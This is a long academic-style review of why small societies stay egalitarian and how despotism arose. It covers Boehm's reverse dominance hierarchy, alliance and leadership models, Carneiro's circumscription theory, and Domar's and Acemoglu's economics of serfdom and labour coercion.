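Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, tried to explain why, in many independent communities of a few dozen to a few hundred people, adult men live roughly as political equals and leaders have little authority or wealth. This seems anomalous because the African great apes have marked hierarchies, as do people in chiefdoms, kingdoms and states.

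Earlier anthropologists had mostly explained egalitarian societies by causes that nobody intended. Nomads cannot carry much property, for example, and a man cannot build a following in a band whose members keep changing. Boehm objected that each of these causes explains only some egalitarian societies, since such societies include gardeners and herders as well as nomadic hunters. These peoples all live in small local groups and dislike bossy leaders. He concluded that followers deliberately keep their leaders weak, and called the result a reverse dominance hierarchy.

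He supported this with a survey of 48 societies, ranging from hunting bands to settled chiefdoms. The sanctions he found start with criticism and ridicule. If those fail, people may disobey the leader, desert him, depose him, expel him or kill him. According to Summers, the survey found such sanctions throughout the hunter-gatherer societies of Australia, North America, Africa and Asia. Desertion is also a form of resistance, because a leader whose followers move to another camp has nobody to lead.

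P2P Foundation's excerpts from the article include reports of killings. In parts of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, people killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, another Australian people, got rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for powerful magic by handing him over to a vengeance party from a neighbouring group. The Yaruro of South America killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders. A !Kung community in southern Africa might execute an extremely aggressive man.

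People in small societies do accept leaders for particular purposes. *Institutionalized Inequality in Small-Scale Societies* (Smith, Mattison and DiNapoli, 2022) describes whale hunters in Indonesia and Alaska who work under a captain and a harpooner, and boat captains who keep a larger share of the catch. Skilled warriors may also lead, even in groups of thousands such as the Cheyenne of the North American Plains. But these leaders usually earn their position and seldom pass it on, so their authority tends to end when they pass their prime.

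### Weapons and the freedom to move

A community can easily kill a would-be ruler only if he has no bodyguards or loyal police. Killing him is also harder where clans feud, because his clan may avenge him, although his own clan can kill him without starting a feud.

In a 1982 comparison of three African hunter-gatherer societies, the anthropologist James Woodburn attributed their equality partly to weapons and partly to people's intentions. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, who hunt with bows, a man can kill an enemy by stealth at little risk to himself, so physical strength gives a bully little protection. A weapon raises a weaker man's chance of winning a lethal fight, and so raises the peace incentive, which is what a stronger man must leave him to avoid one.

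Weapons also make it easier to act together. Summers describes Paul Bingham's argument that projectiles made punishing someone much less dangerous. If ten people can throw spears at one man, the fight is short and he can retaliate against only a few of them. Boehm similarly argued that hunting weapons helped make human ancestors more egalitarian at least 100,000 years ago, although that date is an inference.

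Mobility and weapons alone may explain part of the pattern. *The Evolution of Equality* distinguishes weak egalitarianism, in which differences of rank and wealth are small, from strong egalitarianism, in which people enforce sharing, maintain exchange networks across whole regions and hold rituals that ease the resulting tensions. The weak form may arise when people can move between groups and everyone has access to food and weapons. On this account, the strong form arose to help people cope with bad seasons. If so, some customs that prevent domination may exist mainly because they insure people against hunger.

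### How one alliance can take in the whole group

In Boehm's account, followers intend to keep their leaders weak. *Dynamics of alliance formation and the egalitarian revolution* (Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose, 2008) showed with a computer model that a group-wide alliance could also form without anyone aiming at equality.

The simulated individuals compete for status or mates, and their fighting ability varies from 0 to 10. Pairs come into conflict at random. Each bystander has a 50% chance of noticing a conflict and may then help one side. The chance of helping depends on the bystander's affinity for that individual. Affinity starts at zero, which gives a 5% chance of helping. It rises by one point between two individuals that win on the same side and by half a point between two that lose together, and falls by half a point between opponents. If affinity did not fade over time, six shared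 wins would raise the chance of helping to about 51%.

A coalition's strength is its members' average ability multiplied by the square of their number, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the combined strength of both sides. If a dominant has an ability of 9 and each subordinate has 3, one subordinate alone wins 25% of the time. Two have a strength of 12 and win 57% of the time, and three have a strength of 27 and win 75%.

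Alliances appeared abruptly in the simulations. When groups were slightly larger, or individuals were more aware of conflicts or had longer memories, groups went from having no alliances to having at least one whose members always supported each other. Within an alliance, strong and weak members did about equally well. The group as a whole could remain very unequal, though, because members of a large alliance did much better than everyone else.

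The outcome changed when the researchers added births and deaths and let newcomers inherit the social ties of a parent or role model. Members of the largest alliance won more conflicts and so had more successors, who joined the same alliance. Within several generations, that alliance could include everyone.

Equality did not always last. While an outsider remained, members strengthened their ties by winning against him. Once everyone had joined, every conflict was between allies and weakened the alliance. Gavrilets and colleagues estimated that equality lasts if

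2*Nω*²/*μ* > 10(*V* + 1 − *ω*²)

where *N* is the number of individuals, *ω* is the chance of noticing a conflict, *μ* is the rate at which feelings fade, and *V* measures how much the changes in affinity vary around their average. This version assumes that each individual starts one conflict per unit of time. With the affinity changes given above, *V* is 27.

| Case | Left side | Right side | Prediction |
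|---|---|---|---|
| 20 individuals, *ω* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.05 | 200 | 278 | Alliance breaks up |
| Feelings fade half as fast (*μ* = 0.025) | 400 | 278 | Equality lasts |
| More conflicts noticed (*ω* = 0.6) | 288 | 276 | Equality lasts |
| 30 individuals | 300 | 278 | Equality lasts |

The first two predictions match the simulations, in which the first group cycled between unity and collapse and the second stayed equal. The researchers suggest that larger brains could have carried human ancestors across such a threshold by improving their memory and their awareness of other people's quarrels.

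The model omits much of what makes real resistance difficult. In it, individuals join fights without considering their chances or their possible losses, and the winners share the benefits equally. The researchers advise caution in applying it to living people, including hunter-gatherers.

Restraining a would-be ruler also depends on larger groups being able to win fights. If one man's control of weapons or food gave him a fighting ability of 900, ten people with an ability of 3 each would beat him only a quarter of the time. Gavrilets and colleagues speculate that such changes made equality unstable when the first states arose.

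Subordinates must also know how others are being treated. In *Can justice be fair when it is blind?*, Perret, Powers and colleagues (2018) modelled a group of 500 that already has a leader and a favoured clique. The leader gains by taking more until over a tenth of the group is dissatisfied enough to revolt, so selection pushes leaders to just below that point. Each individual judges the leader by combining its own experience with that of its contacts. When the clique had many contacts and ordinary followers had few, the clique's good opinion spread, and a follower received about a quarter of the leader's income. When followers were well connected and the clique was not, a follower received about half. A well-connected clique made leaders more despotic only where followers had little contact with one another. This may be one reason why small bands, in which everyone hears about everyone else,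 restrain bullies more easily than large populations do.

### How unequal human breeding is

Political equality does not guarantee reproductive equality. Summers describes reproduction among hunter-gatherers as relatively egalitarian, with some men having more children than others but no pronounced differences. Exact comparisons are difficult because the populations are small, as the uncertain estimates for the Emberá and their Afrocolombian neighbours showed.

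The societies in Laura Betzig's 1986 survey are at the other extreme. She found that as hierarchies gained more tiers, elites became more able to kill commoners with impunity and to impose taxes and fines. In her later work on ancient civilisations, she reported that emperors had access to thousands of women and noblemen to hundreds, while many poor men were outcasts. She also thought that despotism had declined in recent history.

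The size of a ruler's harem is a poor measure of skew across a society. The invented cases below use *M*, the index of inequality beyond what chance would produce.

| Men in the population | Children per man | *M* |
|---|---|---|
| Band of 10 | One with 15, the rest with 5 | 0.10 |
| Kingdom of 100,000 | Ruler with 1,000, the rest with 5 | 0.19 |
| Stratified town of 100 | Ten with 30, forty with 5, fifty with none | 2.80 |

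A ruler with a thousand children adds little to the skew of a large kingdom, because his children are a small share of all those born there. Skew becomes extreme when one class of men has many children and another has none, so the noblemen and outcasts in Betzig's evidence matter more than the emperors. Her evidence that power and access to women went together is stronger than her evidence of how many children each class had, because chroniclers had more reason to record a ruler's household than a labourer's.

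### Doubtful reports and ranked foragers

Reports of sanctions vary in quality. An ethnographer who hears about a killing years later learns how the survivors justify it, and they may describe a personal grudge as a defence of the community. Some of the killings in Boehm's catalogue punished violence more than ambition, as when Arctic communities collectively killed repeat murderers. The Yaruro killed their "chief" after contact with outsiders, who may have been the source of his power.

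Boehm set aside the Gebusi of New Guinea, who killed supposed sorcerers they regarded as unusually aggressive, because their ethnographer doubted that they were consciously singling out aggressive men. But he thought that where followers stay vigilant, their control of leaders may become so routine that an observer hardly notices it. That may be true, but it means that an absence of visible sanctions cannot count against his theory.

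Some foragers had rulers. Peoples of North America's Northwest Coast, who lived largely by fishing, had hereditary ranks and held slaves. In Native California, chiefs collected surplus harvests from dozens of households and gave food to those that were short, keeping some for themselves and for feasts. Foragers with such ranks generally lived where food was abundant. Hunting and gathering therefore does not guarantee equality, although these cases fit the view that moving often and being unable to store wealth contribute to it.

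Researchers also disagree about how unequal earlier societies were. Smith and colleagues state the usual view that people like us have existed for at least 200,000 years, but that lasting evidence of institutionalised inequality is nearly absent until about 12,000 years ago. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki challenged the idea that recent bands show what earlier societies were like. In Thomson and colleagues' summary, the pair argued in 2022 that today's foragers often live in marginal habitats and deal with farming neighbours, and that anthropologists have underestimated how often earlier groups were settled, stratified and able to cooperate on a large scale.

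The equality of some well-known bands may be recent. *Primitive communism and mutual aid* discusses Dorothea Bleek, who worked in 1920 and 1921 with the Nharo and the southern !Kung, along what is now the border between Botswana and Namibia. Her comments imply that both had changed from a hierarchical to an egalitarian organisation shortly before. Since then, most foraging peoples have become minorities within states, whose courts and police can also restrain a local strongman. Singh and Glowacki's objection weakens claims about what all humans once did, but not the observation that people in some recent bands combine against bullies.

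### What ethnographers can establish about cause

If a boastful hunter stops boasting after his camp mocks him, an ethnographer has fairly good evidence that the mockery affected him. Showing that such sanctions keep the whole society equal is much harder. The same small groups also move often, store little, share meat and carry weapons, which could explain their equality too, and researchers cannot remove the mockery to see whether a chief emerges.

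Boehm tried to get around this problem by reasoning that if people stay equal in many different environments, the environment is unlikely to be the cause. But equality could have different causes in different environments. Constant movement might keep leaders weak among nomads, and competitive exchange might do so among gardeners, with sanctions adding little in either case.

In *Hunting and the Evolution of Egalitarian Societies*, Hawkes agrees with him that a lack of wealth cannot by itself explain a lack of hierarchy, since great apes have male hierarchies without wealth. But she reviews work, much of it on the Hadza, that challenges the claim that egalitarian arrangements show a distinctively human capacity for cooperation.

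Better evidence would come from comparing societies in which would-be rulers succeeded with similar ones in which they failed, and checking whether sanctions had been weaker in the first group. A list of sanctions is not enough, because people in chiefdoms may also mock and murder their leaders. Neighbouring peoples also borrow customs and inherit them from common ancestors, so 48 societies are not 48 independent cases, and the macaques of Sulawesi are not independent cases either.

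Even a better survey might not separate the effect of resisting a leader from the effect of being able to leave. A band of 20 contains 190 pairs of people who could quarrel, and a village of 200 contains 19,900. Smith and colleagues note that growing communities can deal with this strain by splitting up or by accepting permanent leaders. In a mobile band, followers can move away from a leader who ignores their ridicule, so ethnographers cannot easily tell how much the ridicule would achieve on its own. They could separate the two effects by studying populations hemmed in by desert, sea or hostile neighbours, where people could still combine against a ruler but had nowhere else to live.

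## Archaeological and historical evidence on people who could not leave

Some early farmers lived where a defeated village could not simply move away, such as a river valley with desert on both sides. Several of the first states arose in places like this, and Carneiro (1970), in *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, argued that the enclosure helped to cause them. He called the enclosure of a population by desert, sea, mountains or hostile neighbours "circumscription", and anthropologists call his argument circumscription theory. Zinkina et al. (2016), in *Circumscription Theory*, remark that almost everyone who studies the subject has found the theory appealing.

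### A defeated village in the Amazon and in Peru

Carneiro defined a state as an independent political unit that covers many communities and has a central government with the power to collect taxes, draft people for work or war, and enforce laws. He dated the first one to about 4000 BC. He thought villages would submit to such a government only if forced. But people had also fought wars in many regions where no state arose, so he looked for the conditions in which war produces one.

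In the Amazon basin, villages usually stood at least 10 or 15 miles apart, and each had all the forest it needed. Villages fought for revenge, prestige or women. A defeated village could clear land elsewhere and live about as well as before. The victors could not stop it from leaving, so they rarely tried to collect tribute. Villages also split easily, many before they reached 100 people, and few grew beyond 200.

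On the coast of Peru, farmers lived in short, narrow valleys between mountains, desert and sea. Carneiro proposed this sequence:

1. Villages grew and split until they were farming all the easily usable land in the valley.
2. Farmers built terraces and irrigation canals, but the demand for land grew faster than the supply.
3. Villages began to fight mainly over land, and fought more often.
4. A defeated village had nowhere to go. If the victors neither killed nor expelled its people, they became subjects who paid tribute, and had to grow more food than before.
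5. The winners became chiefdoms, which conquered one another until a single one ruled the valley. Valley states then fought each other, and the process ended with the Inca empire.

War also created classes. Successful warriors became administrators and, with the ruler's relatives, formed an upper class, while prisoners became servants and slaves. Carneiro admitted that he had inferred the Peruvian sequence, though he thought it fitted the archaeological evidence.

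The logic is close to Vehrencamp's, with food in place of offspring. Suppose a village grows 100 units of food a year and needs 70 to survive. If its people could flee and grow 95 in a new clearing, they would leave rather than give up more than 5 in tribute. In a valley they could not leave, the victors could take 30 and then make the villagers grow more.

Enclosure alone doesn't turn the losers of a war into subjects. *The Circumscription Theory* (Carneiro, 2012) describes the Mae Enga of highland New Guinea, who drove defeated enemies off their land and kept it. It also quotes a historian who thought the Mississippian peoples of the south-eastern United States wanted new land and did not want to absorb their enemies. Carneiro thinks victors later switched to taking tribute because pressure on the land grew. That pressure explains why the losers could not flee, but the victors must also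 have expected to gain more from the losers' work than from their empty fields.

### How the theory changed

The Amazon was a difficult case for Carneiro's theory. European travellers in the 1500s found large villages close together along the main river, some of them under paramount chiefs, although forest stretched for hundreds of miles behind the banks. Carneiro's explanation, which he called resource concentration, was that the river's yearly floods left a strip of very fertile soil that farmers could plant every year and villages fought to keep. He also adopted Napoleon Chagnon's idea of social circumscription, in which neighbouring villages, rather than barriers such as mountains, keep people from moving away. Among the Yanomamö, a forest people of about 10,000, villages near the centre of the territory were closer together than those at the edge. They found it harder to move away from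 attackers, fought more, and had larger populations and stronger headmen.

By 2012 Carneiro thought that enclosure speeds up state formation but is not essential to it, since the Olmec and the Maya developed complex chiefdoms or states without strict natural barriers. He also now thought that the first chiefs usually began as temporary war leaders chosen by allied villages, whereas he had earlier believed that the strongest village conquered its neighbours one by one. A war leader's authority lapsed when the fighting stopped, but as wars became more frequent, he acquired a band of warriors personally loyal to him and with their support kept his powers in peacetime. Carneiro's evidence came from northern Venezuela and Guyana in the 16th century, where men who wanted to be village chief had to endure flogging and drink hot pepper juice without flinching. If he is right, constant war removed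 the means that, in Boehm's account, followers used to keep their leaders weak.

The most common criticism of the theory is that land was not scarce in some places where chiefdoms or states arose. Archaeologists have made this objection about the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Yiluo valley in China. Carneiro replied that shortage may be hard to see where farmers clear a patch of forest, plant it and then let it rest for about 20 years. If they plant each plot for 3 years, 13% of their land is under crops at any time. If a land shortage makes them cut the rest period to 12 years, the figure rises to only 20%, and a visitor still sees mostly forest. This is a fair point, but it means that a landscape with few fields doesn't count against the theory unless someone can find out how long the plots rested.

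Carneiro also said he would welcome new factors in the theory if they increased war. Each addition lets the theory cover more cases but also makes it harder to refute, as with the socioecological model of primate societies.

### Whether the pattern could be chance

Carneiro states that the world's first states all arose in enclosed areas. He doesn't count the enclosed farming areas that never produced a state, and we would need that number to judge how much this proves. Suppose that a third of all early farming regions were enclosed, and that seven states arose independently. If enclosure made no difference, the chance of all seven arising in enclosed regions would be about 1 in 2,200. But if the definition of "enclosed" were loose enough to cover three-quarters of farming regions, the chance would be 13%.

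The definition does seem loose. In 1970 Carneiro wrote that the Yellow River valley in northern China was not strictly enclosed, and he attributed the early rise of a state there to rich resources and crowding. In 2012 he approvingly quoted a list by the anthropologist Marvin Harris that classed the same region as sharply enclosed.

A stronger test would measure enclosure the same way everywhere, for instance by how steeply the land's yield falls at the edge of each farming area, and would include areas where no state arose. Carneiro mentions one such area, the grasslands of Kenya and Tanzania, which had no natural barriers or concentrated resources and where he says native chiefdoms never developed. Enclosed valleys without chiefs would be more informative, because they could show the theory to be wrong.

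### Joining circumscription to skew theory

Summers pointed out that Carneiro's barriers are what skew theory calls ecological constraints. A defeated farmer in a valley surrounded by desert has few places to go, much like a wasp when nest sites are scarce. Summers then asked whether the other quantities in skew theory could help explain the rise of despotism over the past 10,000 years.

Farming let groups produce more, and higher output should increase skew when a dominant controls how it is divided. Parents can also defend farmland and pass it on. Subordinate animals may stay without breeding if they could inherit the top position, and Summers suggested that heritable land had a similar effect on younger sons and other relatives in ruling families. Because they stood to inherit a place in a steep hierarchy, they had reason to tolerate it and to stop rivals from overturning it.

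An unrelated subordinate's peace incentive shrinks as its chance of winning a fight falls. Summers's most distinctive proposal is that expensive weapons and long training lowered that chance for commoners. Bronze was costly, and chiefs in Denmark controlled the supply and the smiths. As bronze became more plentiful there, the hierarchy seems to have collapsed. Iron ore was more widely available, and the spread of iron weapons accompanied greater equality in ancient Greece. In medieval Europe, heavily armoured cavalry widened the gap between elites and commoners again, and longbows and later firearms narrowed it.

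These cases fit the proposal, but Summers gathered them as illustrations, and other things changed in each society at the same time. He cites a comparison of 50 societies in which political centralisation was associated with professional soldiers and body armour, but the same pattern would also appear if centralised governments could simply afford better armies. The Aztecs had steep ranks without metal weapons, and he counts them as support because their nobles monopolised armour and got better training with obsidian-edged swords. He found no comparative test, within or between human societies, of the prediction that skew is higher among relatives.

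Summers thought that war did not always favour rulers, because when it became intense enough, they had to arm more of their people and concede more to them.

### Followers who accept a leader

Carneiro's theory begins with one village conquering another. Powers and Lehmann (2014), in *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership*, asked how a despot could emerge inside a group whose members were used to uniting against bullies. A would-be ruler needed a surplus before he could pay an army. They proposed that people first followed leaders voluntarily, because leaders helped them produce more, and later lost the ability to leave.

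The model has 50 patches of land, each able to support about 20 people at first. Each individual prefers either to have a leader or not to have one, and usually passes this preference on to its children. On each patch, a leader is chosen at random from those who want one. The group may then produce a surplus, for example by building an irrigation canal together. Its chance of success is e^(−*γn*), where *n* is the number of people and *γ* measures how quickly coordination breaks down as the group grows. In the main case, *γ* is 0.1 without a leader and 0.01 with one.

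The surplus lets the patch support more people, and part of the benefit lasts into later generations. A leader keeps a share *z* of the surplus and uses it to have more children. Followers' children leave if *z* exceeds the largest share they will tolerate. Each child who leaves has a set probability of dying on the way, and the survivors settle on another patch at random.

The last column of the table shows how much a leader could keep before the land supported no more people, on average, than it would in a leaderless group of the same size. These amounts follow from the model's equations if group size stays fixed, but group size varied in the simulations.

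| People in the group | Chance of a surplus without a leader | Chance with a leader | Most a leader could keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 82% | 50% |
| 40 | 2% | 67% | 92% |
| 80 | 0.03% | 45% | 99.9% |

As a group grows, living without a leader becomes a worse alternative, so a leader can take more without making followers worse off than they would be without one. If leaderless groups coordinate almost as well as led ones (*γ* = 0.02), a leader of 20 people could keep only about 4%, and leadership did not spread in the simulations.

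Where leaders helped a lot, leaderless groups levelled off at around 40 people, while led groups reached about 80. The larger groups then crowded out people on the same patch who preferred to live without a leader. This happened only if the surplus could support many more people; otherwise, hierarchies formed but later collapsed.

In Powers and Lehmann's model, leaders became more despotic as leaving became more dangerous. Each follower added to the surplus, so leaders gained from having more of them. When moving was safe, followers evolved to leave greedy leaders, and leaders shared most of the surplus to keep them. As the risk of dying on the way rose, followers tolerated greedier leaders, and leaders kept more. Followers were always useful to the leader, but, as in the bidding game, this restrained him only when they could leave. Leaders also took more when Powers and Lehmann raised the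 number of extra children a leader could have from the surplus, which the two interpret as a sign that followers are less able to resist.

Archaeology's *Model Suggests Benefits of Hierarchical Cultures* (2014) reported that followers in Powers and Lehmann's model got more than they would have in a leaderless band, even when leaders took a large part of the surplus. In the model, though, doing better means having more children. Powers and Lehmann cite evidence that health declined after farming began, while cemeteries suggest that populations grew. A follower could therefore have more children and still live a harder life.

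The model also makes leadership easier to accept than it often was in history. The leader is chosen at random from everyone who prefers to have one, so a follower's children may lead in the next generation. Peasants under a hereditary king had no such prospect, so something else would have to explain why they accepted his rule.

### The Nile, a Mexican dam and Californian boats

Powers and Lehmann support their first condition, that leaders raised output, with two cases. In prehispanic Mexico, according to the archaeologist Charles Spencer, a faction that wanted to lead built the Purrón Dam. Farmers depended on irrigation and gained by following whoever supplied the water. The population grew, the faction organised many more followers to build a larger dam, and its members began trading the surplus for prestige goods.

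The second case is the Chumash, a seafaring people of southern California's coast and northern Channel Islands. Their large boats required rare materials and teams of specialists, whom only high-status people could organise and pay. The boats opened new fishing grounds and carried more goods, so the area could support more people, and the owners could monopolise the surplus. On the islands, the owners may also have controlled the safest way out. If so, it would be hard to separate the effect of owning the surplus from that of controlling departure.

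Powers and Lehmann's second condition is that leaving was dangerous. Their evidence comes partly from Carneiro's contrast between Peru and the Amazon and partly from the economic historian Robert Allen's 1997 work on ancient Egypt. Allen argued that the deserts beside the Nile made it very hard to leave, so the pharaohs could take a large surplus from farmers. These cases fit the model, but they are not new tests of it, because Carneiro built his theory on the Peru-Amazon contrast.

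Carneiro also compared Egypt with Mesopotamia. The Nile is a single river in a narrow, sharply bounded strip, while the Tigris and Euphrates water a broader plain where the surrounding desert is a less definite barrier. Chiefdoms seem to have appeared earlier in Mesopotamia, but the Nile valley came under one government first and stayed united longer. This is what his theory predicts, though a single river may also have made it easier to move soldiers and collect taxes.

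### Rival explanations of the first states

Allen's account of Egypt also depends on grain being storable, because a ruler has little use for a surplus that rots before he can distribute it. In Summers's summary, Allen treated the harsh surroundings and the storable crops as jointly critical. Storage also complicates Carneiro's main comparison. Many Amazonian villagers lived on manioc, whose roots spoil within days of being dug up unless people process them, whereas farmers in Peru's valleys came to grow maize. Amazonians may have escaped tribute partly because they had little that a conqueror could easily carry off. To separate the effect of storable crops from the effect of being able to leave, we would need cases where defeated Amazonian villagers stayed put, but they usually fled. Bryden, Silverman and Powers (2022), in *Modelling transitions between egalitarian, dynamic leader and absolutist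 power structures*, likewise argue that storage and weapons could have mattered by letting one person control large quantities of resources.

Another view is that hierarchy arose because it saved time. Perret, Hart and Powers (2020), in *From disorganised equality to efficient hierarchy*, simulated groups that talk until they agree. One person speaks to 30 listeners at a time, and each listener moves towards the speaker's opinion by an amount that depends on how much more influential the speaker is. On a scale from 0 to 1, one speech by a leader with the opinion 0.8 moves a follower from 0.2 to 0.5, while a speech by another follower with the same opinion as the leader would move them only to 0.206. Influential people also speak more often, so a single leader in a group of 100 would make about 45% of the speeches.

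Groups with a leader therefore agreed much faster, and their advantage increased with group size, although the leaders knew no more than anyone else. When the researchers let influence evolve, the time saved was enough to produce a few leaders and many followers. The leaders also swayed decisions about how to divide what the group produced. The model explains how leadership could begin without force, but it does not address why followers would accept severe exploitation, which in Powers and Lehmann's model required a high risk of leaving.

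Karl Wittfogel argued in 1957 that farmers in dry regions gave up their independence to build and run large irrigation systems. Carneiro objected that evidence from Mesopotamia, China and Mexico indicated that states existed before large-scale irrigation. Powers and Lehmann avoid this objection because their argument depends only on small-scale leaders and local canals, well before any state.

Other scholars emphasise belief. Jan Vansina held that ideology, more than any other force, produced the kingdoms of tropical Africa. Carneiro replied by citing Eleonora L'vova's observation that oral traditions describe the first rulers of the Luba, Lunda and Kuba states as war chiefs. Those traditions may preserve real events, but dynasties also had reason to portray their founders as warriors.

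*Early State Formation*, described in its subtitle as "a complete rejection" of circumscription theory, argues that the populations of early states lived only where wild or renewable food was unusually abundant. This is closer to Carneiro's later work than the subtitle suggests, since he also came to give rich fishing grounds and river soils a larger role. Abundance can explain why people gathered in a place and why there were so many of them, but not why they obeyed anyone. People who could find equally rich land nearby would have had less reason to obey.

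### Barriers that people made

Rulers and farmers changed how hard it was to leave. A family that had dug canals, or depended on someone else's, would lose its harvest by moving. Carneiro notes that terracing could have the opposite effect, since it turned steep Andean slopes from a barrier into good farmland. War also made leaving harder, because people are slow to admit strangers from hostile groups.

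A dominant may also punish those who try to leave. Summers describes a model by Bernard Crespi and Jennifer Ragsdale in which such punishment makes skew stable under a much wider range of conditions. In the concession model, halving an unrelated subordinate's prospects elsewhere halves the share it needs to stay. A dominant could reduce those prospects by injuring those who leave, even if the land outside stayed just as good, so a map of soils and deserts would not show the change.

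Some people do leave when neighbours are the only barrier. Carneiro thought that villages near the edge of a crowded region could push through the gaps between others, which relieved the pressure on those that remained and delayed the rise of states. He gave western Europe, the Congo and the Maya lowlands as examples. Much later, money may have made it easier to leave again, since, as Summers points out, people could take coins with them when they fled.

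People who can replace their ruler have less need to leave. In Live Science's *Origins of Hierarchy*, Powers said that leaders in democracies rarely become despots because they are easier to remove.

### What graves, walls and palaces can show

No written accounts of the first rulers exist to check these theories against, so archaeologists infer despotism from what people built and buried. A rich grave shows that someone could gather valuable goods, or that the mourners chose to give them, but it is weak evidence of how the dead person ruled. *Burying power*, a paper on an elaborate Neolithic burial at Baʻja in southern Jordan, draws on a distinction between leaders who depend on their group's support and those who rise through networks of other ambitious people. The first kind tend to display their power less openly. Archaeologists could therefore overlook a powerful leader in a village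 of plain graves and overestimate the power of one who liked display.

Walls and earthworks show that people expected attack, but not whether the builders worked willingly or under orders. The absence of such evidence has also misled scholars. Many once believed that the Classic Maya had built a peaceful society under priests. They abandoned this view after the discovery of the Bonampak murals, which depict war and the torture of captives, and later of large earthworks around Tikal. Conquest without fighting is even harder to recognise. The Incas tried persuasion before force, and small states often gave in when the Inca army was nearby, so a conquest could leave no burned houses.

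A palace is better evidence of unequal control, because it shows that somebody commanded a great deal of labour. It cannot show how many children the ruler had or whether the labourers could have lived as well elsewhere. Archaeologists can roughly estimate the labourers' outside option from how far a family would have had to walk to find usable land and whether others already occupied it. This estimate leaves out punishment on the way and relatives who might have taken the family in.

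The order of events is the hardest thing to establish. In circumscription theory, land runs short before chiefs appear, while in Powers and Lehmann's model, leaders appear first and people lose the ability to leave afterwards. Boehm, commenting on the model, said that there are good descriptions of "before" and "after" but nothing from the transition. To find out which came first, archaeologists would need sites in a single valley dated precisely enough to put the first crowded fields, large canals and big houses in order.

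## Economic history of rulers and employers who did or did not need people

From the Middle Ages onwards, European landlords left contracts, tax registers and laws that record how much work they demanded and from whom. Researchers can use these records to test more directly whether being needed protects the weak. The Black Death of 1346–53 and later plagues killed so many people that each surviving worker became more valuable to landowners. Serfdom, under which peasants owed a landlord unpaid work and could not move away without his consent, then declined in much of western Europe, but landlords in much of eastern Europe imposed it or made it harsher.

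### Free land, free peasants and idle landowners

The economist Evsey Domar tried to explain why scarce workers might lose their freedom in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), published in a journal in 1970 as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*. His main case was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a century later. Moscow was at war with Poland-Lithuania or Sweden in 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595. It could not pay its army from taxes, so it gave soldiers land and expected them to live off the peasants there. Meanwhile, Russian conquests along the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants left central Russia to farm it.

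Suppose a family can grow 100 units of food a year on its own farm, needs 50 to live, and can find empty land anywhere. A landowner who wants its labour has to let it keep 100 units, so he gains nothing. If the government forbids the family to move, he can take 50. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work cannot all exist together, although any two of them can. The American North had free land and free farmers, while Russia came to have free land and landowners who did not work.

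In this argument, landowners have a reason to tie peasants to the land because peasant labour is valuable. If the population grew until an extra family added only 55 units, a landowner could hire a free family for that amount, and forcing them to work would save him only 5. He would do better to live on rent from his land, and the peasants would be free but poor.

Russian landowners disagreed about serfdom. The greatest of them could attract peasants by offering privileges and protection, so they favoured free movement. Soldiers who held land were losing peasants to them and wanted that movement stopped. Villages also objected when members left, because those who stayed had to pay the missing members' taxes. The government gradually sided with the soldiers. In terms of the animal models, this ended a bidding game in which several dominants had competed for the same helpers.

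Domar admitted that his argument could not predict what a government would do. If the population falls, peasants gain economically but landowners also have more reason to take away their freedom.

### Why England and Bohemia went different ways

England was short of labour after 1348, yet serfdom did not return. Domar had no good economic explanation. He considered whether landowners had switched to sheep, which need more land and fewer workers, but English wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400. He suspected that landowners disagreed about letting peasants move freely, since those who had lost the most peasants would welcome it and those who had lost the fewest would oppose it.

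*Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) describes how later historians argued about the difference. Michael Postan thought population losses weakened serfdom in England because serfs could take over vacant farms or find work in towns. Robert Brenner replied in 1976 that labour had become scarcer all over Europe, while serfdom declined in some places and intensified in others. He concluded that class struggles decided the outcome. Klein and colleagues accept that comparing countries cannot confirm Domar's idea, but they think such comparisons cannot refute it either, because the countries also had different laws and governments.

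In Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, landlords made it very hard for serfs to leave. Between 1450 and 1500, the crown and parliament passed laws that let landlords demand more labour and restrict movement. A serf who wanted to leave needed his landlord's permission and often had to pay a fee or find a replacement. Landlords stood to gain by keeping runaways from other estates, so the state punished those who didn't return them. As late as 1750–1800, only 3–4% of Bohemians lived in towns of more than 5,000 people, compared with 17–19% of western Europeans.

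By 1757 the average Bohemian village of 13 households owed its landlord 27 days of human labour a week, or about two days per household. Many households also had to bring draught animals.

### A model with both effects

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) combines Domar's argument and Postan's in one model. An employer decides how much to spend on coercion, such as armed guards, confiscated papers or influence over the courts, and at the same time offers a worker terms. If she refuses, she gets her outside option, *ū*, minus *g*, the harm he can do her as she escapes. If she accepts, she chooses her effort, *a*, which is the probability that the job succeeds. The employer cannot observe her effort, so he pays her if the job succeeds and may punish her if it fails.

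His best level of coercion satisfies

*χ*′(*g*) = *a*/*η*

where *η* measures how expensive coercion is and *χ*′(*g*) is how steeply the expense rises as he uses more of it. Coercion therefore increases with effort. The threat lets him offer a lower wage, and he saves that money each time the job succeeds. A worker who tries hard succeeds more often, so threatening her saves him more.

In the table's example, coercion of strength *g* costs the employer *g*² and effort *a* costs the worker −ln(1 − *a*) − *a*, so the formula gives *g* = *a*/2.

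| Case | Effort (*a*) | Coercion (*g*) | Wage if the job succeeds | Worker's gain overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful job worth 2.5, outside option 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| Successful job worth 3.5 | 0.69 | 0.34 | 1.32 | 0.16 |
| Outside option 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 1.24 | 0.42 |

When the work becomes more valuable, the worker's wage rises but she is worse off, because she works harder under a stronger threat. This may be why some historians found that slaves in the American South were productive and had incomes close to those of free workers. Good pay is therefore weak evidence of good treatment. When the worker's outside option rises by 0.2, her gain rises by 0.21, and the extra 0.01 comes from the employer coercing her slightly less.

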